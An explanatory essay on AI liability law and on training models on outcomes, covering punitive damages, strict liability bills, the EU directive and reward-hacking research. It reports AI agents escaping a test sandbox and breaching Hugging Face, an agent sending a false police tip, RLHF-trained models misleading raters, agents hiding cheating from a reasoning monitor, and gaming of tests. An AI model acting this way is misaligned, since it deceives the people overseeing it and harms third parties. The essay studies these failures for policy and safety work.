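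Weil's $20 million figure is right only if the injuries were certain to happen. If the trial had just a 10 percent chance of causing them, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay only $200 million on average. The total should then be $20 billion, or $200 million for each participant, by the same reasoning as the ordinary penalty multiplier. The formula gives this result if CT is the harm expected before deployment, which is how Weil defines it. But he also suggests that courts could measure the harm the system actually did, which would make the award too small.

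### Fewer warnings, same danger

A developer could avoid these damages by preventing near misses without reducing the larger danger. For instance, it might train its system to behave impeccably in clinical trials without finding out why the system had been willing to deceive people. The developer's accident record would improve, but people would lose the near misses as a warning of the larger danger.

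Weil accepts that this is a real problem and replies that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. They should apply only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. Under the formula, if a developer halves its expected compensable harm without changing N, CT falls by half. Each remaining victim then receives twice as much in punitive damages, so the developer's expected punitive bill stays at $2 billion.

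This protection fails when near misses become very rare. If the chance of one falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the award needed rises from $20 billion to $200 billion. A developer with $100 billion can't pay that, so its expected bill falls to $1 billion. At a chance of 0.1 percent, its expected bill is only $100 million, though the risk of catastrophe hasn't changed. A developer that eliminates near misses pays nothing, however much weight the most revealing accidents carry.

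Weil acknowledges that his proposal would work badly if developers expected few near misses. The threat of liability could deter them even if no near miss happened, as long as they thought one was likely. He sees no strong reason to expect that near misses will be rare, and suggests that some systems will reveal themselves early because they have narrow goals or misjudge their chances. But a system capable enough to cause the worst disasters may also be good at hiding its intentions until it can succeed. The proposal answers Yudkowsky's objection that nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone, but only for dangers that first appear on a smaller scale.

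The size of the award would also depend on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe that a reasonable developer would have seen when it deployed the system. If the jury chose 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, each participant's punitive damages would fall from $20 million to $2 million. Weil argues that such errors do little damage if juries aren't biased in one direction, and that juries can learn from how the system failed. However, hindsight would probably push their estimates upwards, and nobody could measure that bias without a record of catastrophes to compare the estimates with. A small real injury triggers the sanction, but the size of the sanction depends almost entirely on an evaluator's judgment of the developer's conduct.

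The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula that would raise damages according to how many danger signs an accident showed. This would limit the jury's discretion, but Weil considers the formula arbitrary and thinks juries would still have to argue about whether a system showed each sign.

American law would also have to allow punitive damages even when the defendant wasn't reckless, and allow them to reach 200 times each participant's compensation. Weil doesn't expect courts to make these changes on their own, so he looks mainly to legislatures.

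### Acting before the harm

If a jury can estimate a catastrophic risk after a near miss, a government could try to estimate it beforehand and charge the developer for it. A developer worth $100 billion can't pay for a $1 trillion disaster, but it can pay $2 billion for a 0.2 percent chance of causing one. The charge wouldn't depend on an accident coming to light, so hiding near misses would help the developer only if it misled whoever made the estimate.

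In the interview with Filan, Weil says he generally likes such taxes and used to campaign for one on carbon. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks. A tax on size would give developers a reason to build smaller models but not safer ones. He argues that if officials could measure each model's risk accurately, they might as well decide directly whether to allow the model.

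He prefers a compromise in which a regulator decides how much harm a model could do and requires the developer to carry that much insurance. The developer may then deploy the model if it can find an affordable policy or show that it has enough money of its own. The regulator would have to judge only how bad the worst case could be, and the insurer would judge how likely it was. The insurer brings a cautious outside view to the decision, but the scheme can't cover harm beyond what insurers will accept.

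Shavell compared liability with direct regulation in 1984. Liability makes use of what companies know about their own risks, while regulation still works when they couldn't pay for the harm or would escape a lawsuit. Because neither is perfect, he concluded that governments should often use both, with a minimum standard that companies must meet and liability to encourage them to do more. Two years later, he added that officials may not know which precautions to require, and that safety rules, like negligence liability, don't stop companies from doing too much of a risky activity.

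Weil stresses that a jury applying his formula has to estimate how dangerous a system was, but a regulator also has to know what would make it safer. Rules may come too early, before anyone has seen how the technology fails, and they give developers little reason to look for better methods. Ramakrishnan still considers advance regulation urgent because he worries that liability alone would discourage developers from looking for risks. He would give government bodies or independent experts the power to check that developers properly investigate and reduce those risks.

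A developer's liability and compulsory insurance may be enough for ordinary accidents, but if a disaster would cost more than any company could pay, a regulator, tax authority or insurer has to judge the danger beforehand. The developer can then benefit from persuading the evaluator that its system is safe, which harm-based sanctions were supposed to prevent. Texas insurers could at least check an oil company's claims against its record of spills and neglected wells. An evaluator of frontier AI would have to rely much more on tests and on information from the developer.

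## Would strict liability make AI developers more careful?

American officials who oppose new AI rules often point to liability law as the alternative. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Current American law does not clearly make them liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who pays for harm by an AI agent or how careful its developer must be.

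### The law in December 2026

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove that a developer was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model.

Some victims' lawyers also argue that a chatbot is a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that her product claims could go ahead if they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. This early ruling did not find the app defective. Kahn (2026) notes in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy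 in October 2026, so people with similar claims may struggle to collect even if they win. OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harms.

Calling a model a product doesn't make liability fully strict, because American courts usually judge a product's design by a standard close to negligence. Ramakrishnan also expects product liability to miss some of the most important cases, such as models a developer uses only internally.

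European law is more favourable to victims. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the injury, but does not have to prove that the company was negligent.

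The directive also makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it should disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If a defect exists and typically causes the kind of harm the victim suffered, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

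This should help people who can't see inside a model, but the directive stops short of full strict liability. A company can usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and loss of data they don't use for work at all.

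### Which harms would count?

American legislators and campaigners have proposed several new rules. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, a model bill from July 2026 for states to adopt, has the highest threshold. In the text by Tsalidis, in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, frontier developers are strictly liable only for harm that reaches one of four levels:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
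- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply

Deaths, injuries and property damage can accumulate toward the threshold over twelve months, so a hundred separate suicides could count if the families showed that one developer's chatbots had caused them. If the damage came to $900 million, the victims would have to rely on other law, but at $1.1 billion the developer would owe all of it without proof of fault. The threshold also excludes near misses, which are the basis of Weil's proposal for punitive damages.

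The AI LEAD Act would cover much smaller harms. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley). Under the bill's text, *S. 2937* (U.S. Senate, 2025), victims could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous.

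Only the last of these claims is strict. Even under that claim, a victim who blames the design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, which is close to showing that the developer was careless. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes a 2026 Senate draft that has similar terms and would cover financial loss, damaged reputations and psychological anguish as well as physical harm.

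Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy also proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, a negligence rule that covers only hacking. Graham (2026) reported its introduction on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the bill would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it failed to take reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

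The CLAIM Act comes closest to general strict liability for AI agents. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the act would make suing easier for third parties. It is only a discussion draft, which Representative Lori Trahan released on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would instead limit developers' liability.

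Congress has not enacted any of the federal proposals. According to Axios, the main federal law specific to AI so far is the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI reported that its own AI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broken into Hugging Face's systems that month. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says that METR, which evaluates AI models, later attributed the attack to about 700 agents.

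The first steps from harm to sanction were unusually easy in this case because OpenAI itself identified the cause. Incidents at Anthropic show how easily those steps can fail. According to Kahn, an Anthropic research agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and tried to fill in American visa applications. Anthropic told the authorities months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its logs. The police had flagged the tip as spam, so probably nobody would have connected it to Anthropic if the company hadn't searched its logs.

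After Anthropic's disclosure, a White House task force told developers to report such incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Eastland notes that the task force did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, and for any business it lost. It would have to show that OpenAI had been careless in containing the agents. The escape is evidence of carelessness, but OpenAI could argue that its precautions were reasonable when it took them. A court might also refuse to compensate purely economic losses, as the courts did when the Buffalo River flood cost Cargill money.

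Ramakrishnan wants courts to remove both obstacles when a model's behavior closely resembles that of a person committing a serious crime. Victims could then recover economic losses, and a jury could consider the case without further proof that the developer was careless.

Other claims are less certain. According to Stanciuc, Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. Any users whose data the agents took might have privacy claims, but some would struggle to show what they had lost.

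State attorneys general can act without having suffered a loss. Axios reports that more than a dozen have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach, and these requests could lead to cases under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. Law professor Paul Ohm told senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers could support civil cases against developers, but he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

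The table shows how each rule would treat a claim by Hugging Face if it had been in force at the time.

| Rule | Would OpenAI have to pay Hugging Face? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | Only if OpenAI was careless and the court compensates economic loss |
| EU directive | No, because companies can't claim |
| AI LEAD Act | Perhaps for careless design, but probably not strictly, because OpenAI was still testing the models |
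| AI Agent Accountability Act | Only if OpenAI lacked reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act | Probably, even if OpenAI took reasonable care |
| ARCH Act | Not unless the damage exceeded $1 billion or disrupted critical infrastructure |

Besides the CLAIM Act, three of these rules impose strict liability at least in part, but none of the three would clearly make OpenAI pay without proof of carelessness. The EU directive and the strict part of the AI LEAD Act are designed for products that companies sell, while the agents came from a test. The ARCH Act covers development and training, but only for disasters.

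If Hugging Face won, OpenAI could probably afford to pay. But ordinary damages would cover only what Hugging Face lost, not the risk that escaped agents would attack a hospital instead. If the breach cost Hugging Face $5 million, for example, an award of that size would give OpenAI little reason to spend $50 million on better containment, unless it expected further escapes or feared for its reputation.

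### Benefits the developer can't collect

Weil thinks that making developers bear the full cost of the risks they create would discourage only those projects whose risks exceed their benefits.

Ramakrishnan replies that a developer also creates benefits that it can't charge for. If it pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit, it may abandon a model that does far more good than harm. Suppose a diagnostic chatbot produces $200 million of benefit after its running costs, of which the developer keeps $30 million as profit. The developer takes reasonable care, but wrong diagnoses still do $50 million of harm. Society gains $150 million overall, but under strict liability the developer would lose $20 million, so it withdraws the chatbot. Under negligence, it owes nothing for these errors and keeps the chatbot available.

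A negligence rule can lead to the opposite error, the release of a product that does more harm than good. If the same chatbot produced only $40 million of benefit and the developer still kept $30 million, society would lose $10 million overall. The developer would release it anyway unless it expected a court to find the release itself negligent.

In the 1880 case *Powell v. Fall*, an English court said that a dangerous machine that doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it does "is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". Ramakrishnan thinks this view assumes that markets work better than they do. He points to vaccine makers, who probably left the market or produced too little partly because of lawsuits. According to Nora Freeman Engstrom, a legal scholar he cites, a law that shielded manufacturers revived vaccine research.

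Shavell and Weil would combine strict liability with a subsidy for the benefits that a developer can't collect. In the first version of the chatbot example, the right subsidy is $170 million, which would bring the developer's gain from the chatbot to $150 million, the same as society's. Weil notes that Congress already spends billions on AI subsidies, and he thinks letting developers escape the cost of harm is a poorly targeted substitute for subsidies. He adds that if developers can make their models much safer without making them much less useful, strict liability will mostly lead them to do that.

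Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could calculate these subsidies for models with so many uses. His more important objection is that a general subsidy wouldn't affect how a model responds to particular questions. Suppose answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine brings users $10 million of benefit and the developer $400,000 of extra revenue, but a few people use the answers to harm themselves, causing $1 million of harm. A strictly liable developer loses $600,000 by answering, so it trains the model to refuse. A subsidy for the whole chatbot doesn't change that, because the developer receives it either way.

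Developers already think about this trade-off. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, which warns against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability".

A subsidy that depended on the value of each answer would solve the problem, but nobody can measure that value. Ramakrishnan's reply therefore seems right about subsidies, though it is less convincing as an argument for negligence. Under a negligence rule, a court would also have to judge whether particular answers were justified, and he accepts that errors and legal costs can still make developers too cautious. He relies on judges to dismiss weak claims early.

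The importance of the objection depends on how much of the benefit the developer collects. A company that sells a diagnostic tool to hospitals can charge for much of the value it provides, while one that answers medical questions for free does not.

### Harm done by users

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. Under a completely general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the victim for the theft, even though the model only taught an ordinary skill. He thinks virtually every court would reject that result.

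In another of his examples, a university carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. Making the original developer pay would discourage it from sharing its models with hospitals and universities. General-purpose models also have so many uses that developers can't foresee every misuse, which makes the risk hard to insure.

The American proposals would treat the university case differently. Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer would not be strictly liable for harm that came solely from a substantial modification. Under the ARCH Act, if the harm were catastrophic, the developer could be liable for all of it and the university for none. Victims could still sue the university for negligence.

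Legislators could limit strict liability to unusually dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that it is hard to say which abilities qualify. If a model's ability to attack critical infrastructure qualifies, a court would have to decide whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated software does too. Courts usually reserve this kind of strict liability for uncommon activities, so it could stop applying as more companies build models with the same abilities. Courts have also generally refused to extend it to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, that others misuse.

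Legislatures can override those precedents. The ARCH Act also avoids much of the difficulty of classifying abilities, because its main test is the harm that occurred. A court can count deaths more easily than it can decide whether finding a software flaw is an unusually dangerous ability. But developers would still have to decide which abilities to restrict before any harm occurred, and they might restrict useful ones.

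These objections hardly apply to the breach of Hugging Face, because nobody had misused a model and the public gained nothing from the intrusion. Charging developers for such breaches would give them a reason to contain their agents better without making them withhold useful answers from customers. It might still discourage them from running risky tests or looking for signs of an escape, as charges for other hard-to-trace harms might.

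Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability for clear malfunctions, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide, would largely avoid his objections. A failure that obvious is strong evidence that the developer was careless. But he prefers to stay within negligence law and let the jury infer carelessness from the malfunction, or even make the developer prove it was careful.

Strict liability still looks better for agents that a company runs itself, because the company chooses how many to run and how closely to watch them, and outsiders see little of either. Ramakrishnan's case for negligence is stronger when users cause the harm, because a developer can often prevent misuse only by making the model less useful to everyone else.

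### Models that anyone can download

Both the benefits a developer isn't paid for and the misuse are especially large for open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it and gives the largest AI companies more competition, but the developer usually earns nothing when other people run the model on their own computers. The developer also can't see how they use the model or withdraw it later.

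People can also remove or get around an open model's safeguards. According to 葉, the British security company Mindgard got a Chinese model, Kimi K3, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and weapons. 葉 also reports that more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged policymakers in a letter not to ban open-weight models, arguing that these models help defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that they help.

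Ramakrishnan expects the case for publishing weights to grow stronger as dangerous abilities spread. If attackers can already get similar models elsewhere, another release may help defenders more than it helps attackers. But he calls the overall effect of AI on attack and defence an open question.

The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity. The ARCH Act, by contrast, would make the developer strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by a model, or by any model that others derived from it, for five years after its release. The time limit makes the risk easier to insure, but the weights remain available after that period ends.

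Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring its developer $50 million from new customers and everyone else $2 billion in benefits. It would also create a 1 percent chance of an attack causing $10 billion in damage, an expected harm of $100 million. The total benefits would far exceed the expected harm, but a company that could pay for all the damage would keep the weights private to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. A company with only $3 billion would publish them, because its expected liability would be at most $30 million. It would still publish them if the benefits to everyone else were only $10 million, even though the release would then do more harm than good.

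Liability also doesn't cover some indirect harms of publishing model weights. In a hypothetical example from Weil, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up with American ones. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases a dangerous model. No court would plausibly make Meta pay for the resulting harm, so Weil suggests that governments may need to regulate open models directly.

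American courts may also struggle to collect from foreign developers. The AI LEAD Act would require those developers to appoint a US agent to accept lawsuits, and would bar them from deploying their systems in the country if they refused. The threat of a ban would pressure a company that sells access to its model, but would do little about weights people had already downloaded.

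## What do AI systems learn when they are trained on outcomes?

If OpenAI had to pay for the breach of Hugging Face, the payment alone would not change its agents. Real harm can change a model's behaviour if the developer retrains the model after something goes wrong, or if training bases rewards on what happened rather than on a rater's opinion of the answer.

### From the developer to the model

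A developer can respond to a lawsuit by retraining the model, but it could also filter the model's answers, add a warning, restrict who can use the product, or pay and carry on. None of these other responses changes the model. Lawsuits are also slow, so the developer may have replaced the model by the time it pays, and any correction would then be made to the model's successor.

A developer that does retrain has to turn the harm into a training signal. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call the usual method "patching", in which developers notice bad behaviour and change the reward so that it no longer favours that behaviour. This works only for behaviour they can detect. Suppose a shopping assistant misleads 20 customers in every 1,000. It tells ten of them plain falsehoods, which the developer finds in its logs, and the other ten half-truths, which the developer misses. Training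 against the falsehoods might make the assistant more honest, or it might lead the assistant to tell more half-truths instead. The developer would find the same drop in falsehoods in both cases, just as injury claims in the warehouse fell whether the employer bought lifting equipment or offered a staff prize.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to detect cheating by reading coding agents' written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained hard against it, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning. A large damages award gives a developer more reason to look for hidden failures, but it doesn't provide a method for removing them.

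### Approval and checked results

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The score can come from human approval, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the first model learns to give answers that the second scores highly. The score can also come from a checked result, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation gives the right number. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as extending RLHF to fields like mathematics and coding. A completed sale could also serve as a checked result. Approval works like a conduct-based sanction, while a checked result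 works more like an outcome-based contract.

Training on approval can teach a model to win over its raters without getting better at the task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Training the model raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and in one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 65 percent of wrong answers after training, up from 41 percent before.

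The programming half of the experiment also shows that a weak check of results, like a hurried rater, can teach a model to produce faulty work that passes. The evaluators tended to test a program with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. The models learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

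### Knowing the truth and reporting it

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on approval loses track of the truth or just stops reporting it. They used a simulated shopping assistant that could see product details hidden from the customer, and varied what it knew about the feature the customer wanted. When a small model was told that the product lacked the feature, it claimed the product had it in 12 percent of cases before approval training and 68 percent after. When the information was missing, such claims rose from 21 to 85 percent.

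The researchers estimated what the model believed by giving it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it assigned to each answer. They then calculated

1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. A score near 0 means that its claims depend closely on its beliefs, and a score near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. Training raised the score by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the truth so much as less committed to reporting it. Probabilities on multiple-choice questions are an imperfect measure of belief, but they fit the idea that reward can leave a model's knowledge largely intact while changing what it does with that knowledge.

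### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

A customer who rates an assistant's advice on the spot has to predict how the purchase will turn out, so the assistant can raise its rating by making the customer too optimistic. An earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tried to prevent this by delaying the rating until after a simulated purchase. A larger language model played the customer. It chose a product or bought nothing, found out whether the product met its needs, and then compared two assistants. The assistant's promises did not affect the simulated result, so exaggeration no longer helped.

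The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with assistants trained in the two ways. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and buying nothing scored 0. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
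|---|---|---|
| Customer's rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Customer's rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that feedback based on consequences can correct errors that immediate approval misses.

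The setting was easy, though, because the harm was a missing product feature, which is simple to check and appears at once. A language model supplied all the ratings used in training. Only the outcome for the customer giving the rating counted, so the rating need not have changed if a recommended heater had set fire to a neighbour's house.

### What a sale leaves out

Models can also be trained on success in competition. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winning messages. The table shows results for a version of the training that also used the audience's comments. The gain is the percentage of contests that the trained model won against its untrained version, minus 50.

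| Task and model | Gain | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. But most of the increases were small, and success and deception did not always rise together. For example, Qwen's sales pitches became about 40 percent more likely to mislead but won hardly any more customers.

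The experiment is weaker evidence against outcome rewards than it first appears, because the simulated customers chose the pitch they preferred but never received a product. They therefore couldn't discover that a claim was false, such as the claim that the case was silicone. Although a sale is an outcome for the seller, for the buyer it is closer to a rating given before the product arrives.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of a sales model on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. The company had trained the model to prefer replies that moved customers towards a purchase, but had also given it 34,000 examples of respecting store policy and making only supported claims. Revenue per visitor was 10 percent higher than without the model, and returns and complaints were no higher. A version trained without those examples did slightly better on a sales test but scored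 58 percent on following store policy, compared with 73 percent for the full version and 65 percent for the original model. This suggests that the examples, rather than the reward for selling, made the model follow store policy more closely.

The figures need independent confirmation because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the model and did not register the study, and the paper gives two different margins for judging the model against human staff. Returns and complaints come closest to measuring harm in the trial, but the company used them to check the model, not to train it.

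Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, trained an AI seller on profit alone in simulated negotiations. The seller had to work out how much each buyer would pay for each product. It got better at matching products to buyers, although it wasn't rewarded directly for doing so, so training on profit evidently made it better at judging buyers. The researchers measured its profits, its matches and how often it broke the negotiation rules, but those measures don't show whether it treated buyers honestly.

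### Cheating that takes more than one step

An outcome reward also gives a model an incentive to influence how the outcome is later measured. Farquhar and colleagues had a model write tests for a programming problem and then write a program, which they scored on those tests. They also rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for being thorough.

In a simplified version of the experiment, a model writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. Correct tests earn 1 point, whether thorough or trivial, and the program earns up to 1 point for the share of tests it passes. A model that writes thorough tests and passes 60 percent of them earns 1.6 points, while one that writes trivial tests and passes them all earns 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the program's points too, so it favours trivial tests. In the experiment, the model learned to write tests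 that all had the same answer. Its score rose, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back.

MONA, the alternative that Farquhar and colleagues propose, trains each step only on

r + a

where r is the immediate reward and a is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. Thorough and trivial tests then both earn 1 point at the first step, so training gives the model no reason to prefer the trivial ones. With the same rewards, MONA produced a model with a lower measured score but better programs.

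A second experiment shows why the forecast must not depend on results. A model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loans from those summaries. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this, but the cheating returned when the researchers based the approval of each summary on the loan decision it led to. The outcome reward taught the model a real pattern in the data but could not teach it why it shouldn't use nationality, because ignoring nationality made its decisions less accurate.

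Farquhar and colleagues therefore disagree with the remedy in *RLHS*. They accept that ratings given after the outcome may reduce flattery, which takes only one step, but they expect such ratings to encourage longer schemes. MONA can't prevent flattery and rules out good strategies that an overseer wouldn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems. According to *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), researchers don't yet know how far approval can depend on results before MONA turns back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

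Each method may suit different tasks. A shopping assistant that answers one question has little chance to manipulate the simulated delivery, but an agent that works for days may be able to influence its own evaluation. In *SpecBench* (2026), the gap between coding agents' success on the measured task and on the real one grew from 26 percent after 10 steps to 58 percent after 100. MONA avoids some of this risk by going back to judging conduct, so it depends on an overseer who can recognise a good step before seeing its results.

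### When a checker accepts a cheat

A faulty check can also affect models that aren't being trained. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one wrong test. Agents could pass that test only by breaking an explicit rule against cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat.

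When Vaid added to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised an agent, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Most agents still cheated, perhaps because the record both suggested that cheating was allowed and showed them a method that worked. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These models did not change during the experiment, so its results can't show what training on accepted cheats would do. Vaid leaves open whether such cheats would cause lasting harm if they entered a training set.

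### Does the model come to care about the harm?

Training on outcomes corrects a model's beliefs about what earns reward. The models in these experiments learned what raters like, what buyers will pay and which tests are easy to pass. If the reward also falls when someone gets hurt, a model can learn to avoid that harm. It may do so because it has come to care about people, or because it has learned which injuries reduce its score. The second case is like a blasting contractor who waits for an empty road only to avoid a lawsuit.

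Some evidence suggests that training on outcomes changes more than beliefs about reward. The assistant that *RLHS* trained on simulated purchases also did better on general tests. It scored 0.50 on tests of avoiding invented information, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings. It had apparently learned something that applies beyond selling televisions, but a habit of not overstating what it knows could explain the improvement without any concern for customers.

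*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models rewarded for cheating in training also behaved worse in separate tests. Training them where cheating was harder reduced the effect, and so did inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that cheating is acceptable there. The researchers also tried to prevent the effect by implanting a belief with synthetic documents. The model's behaviour suggested that it had absorbed the belief, but cheating in training still made it behave worse elsewhere.

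*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) finds that ordinary task rewards can reinforce rule-breaking even when the model has been told the rules and is doing more genuine work. It proposes training models on consequences that a program can verify in many situations. That could teach a model to avoid a wider range of harms, but the model would still need testing on harms the reward leaves out.

For a more direct test, researchers could train a shopping assistant on what happens to its customers, then give it a chance to make a sale that would benefit the customer but injure a stranger, with no effect on any rating. If the assistant recommended the product, it would have learned to protect customers but not strangers. If it refused, researchers would have to check that it hadn't already refused such sales before the training. None of the experiments described here included that comparison.
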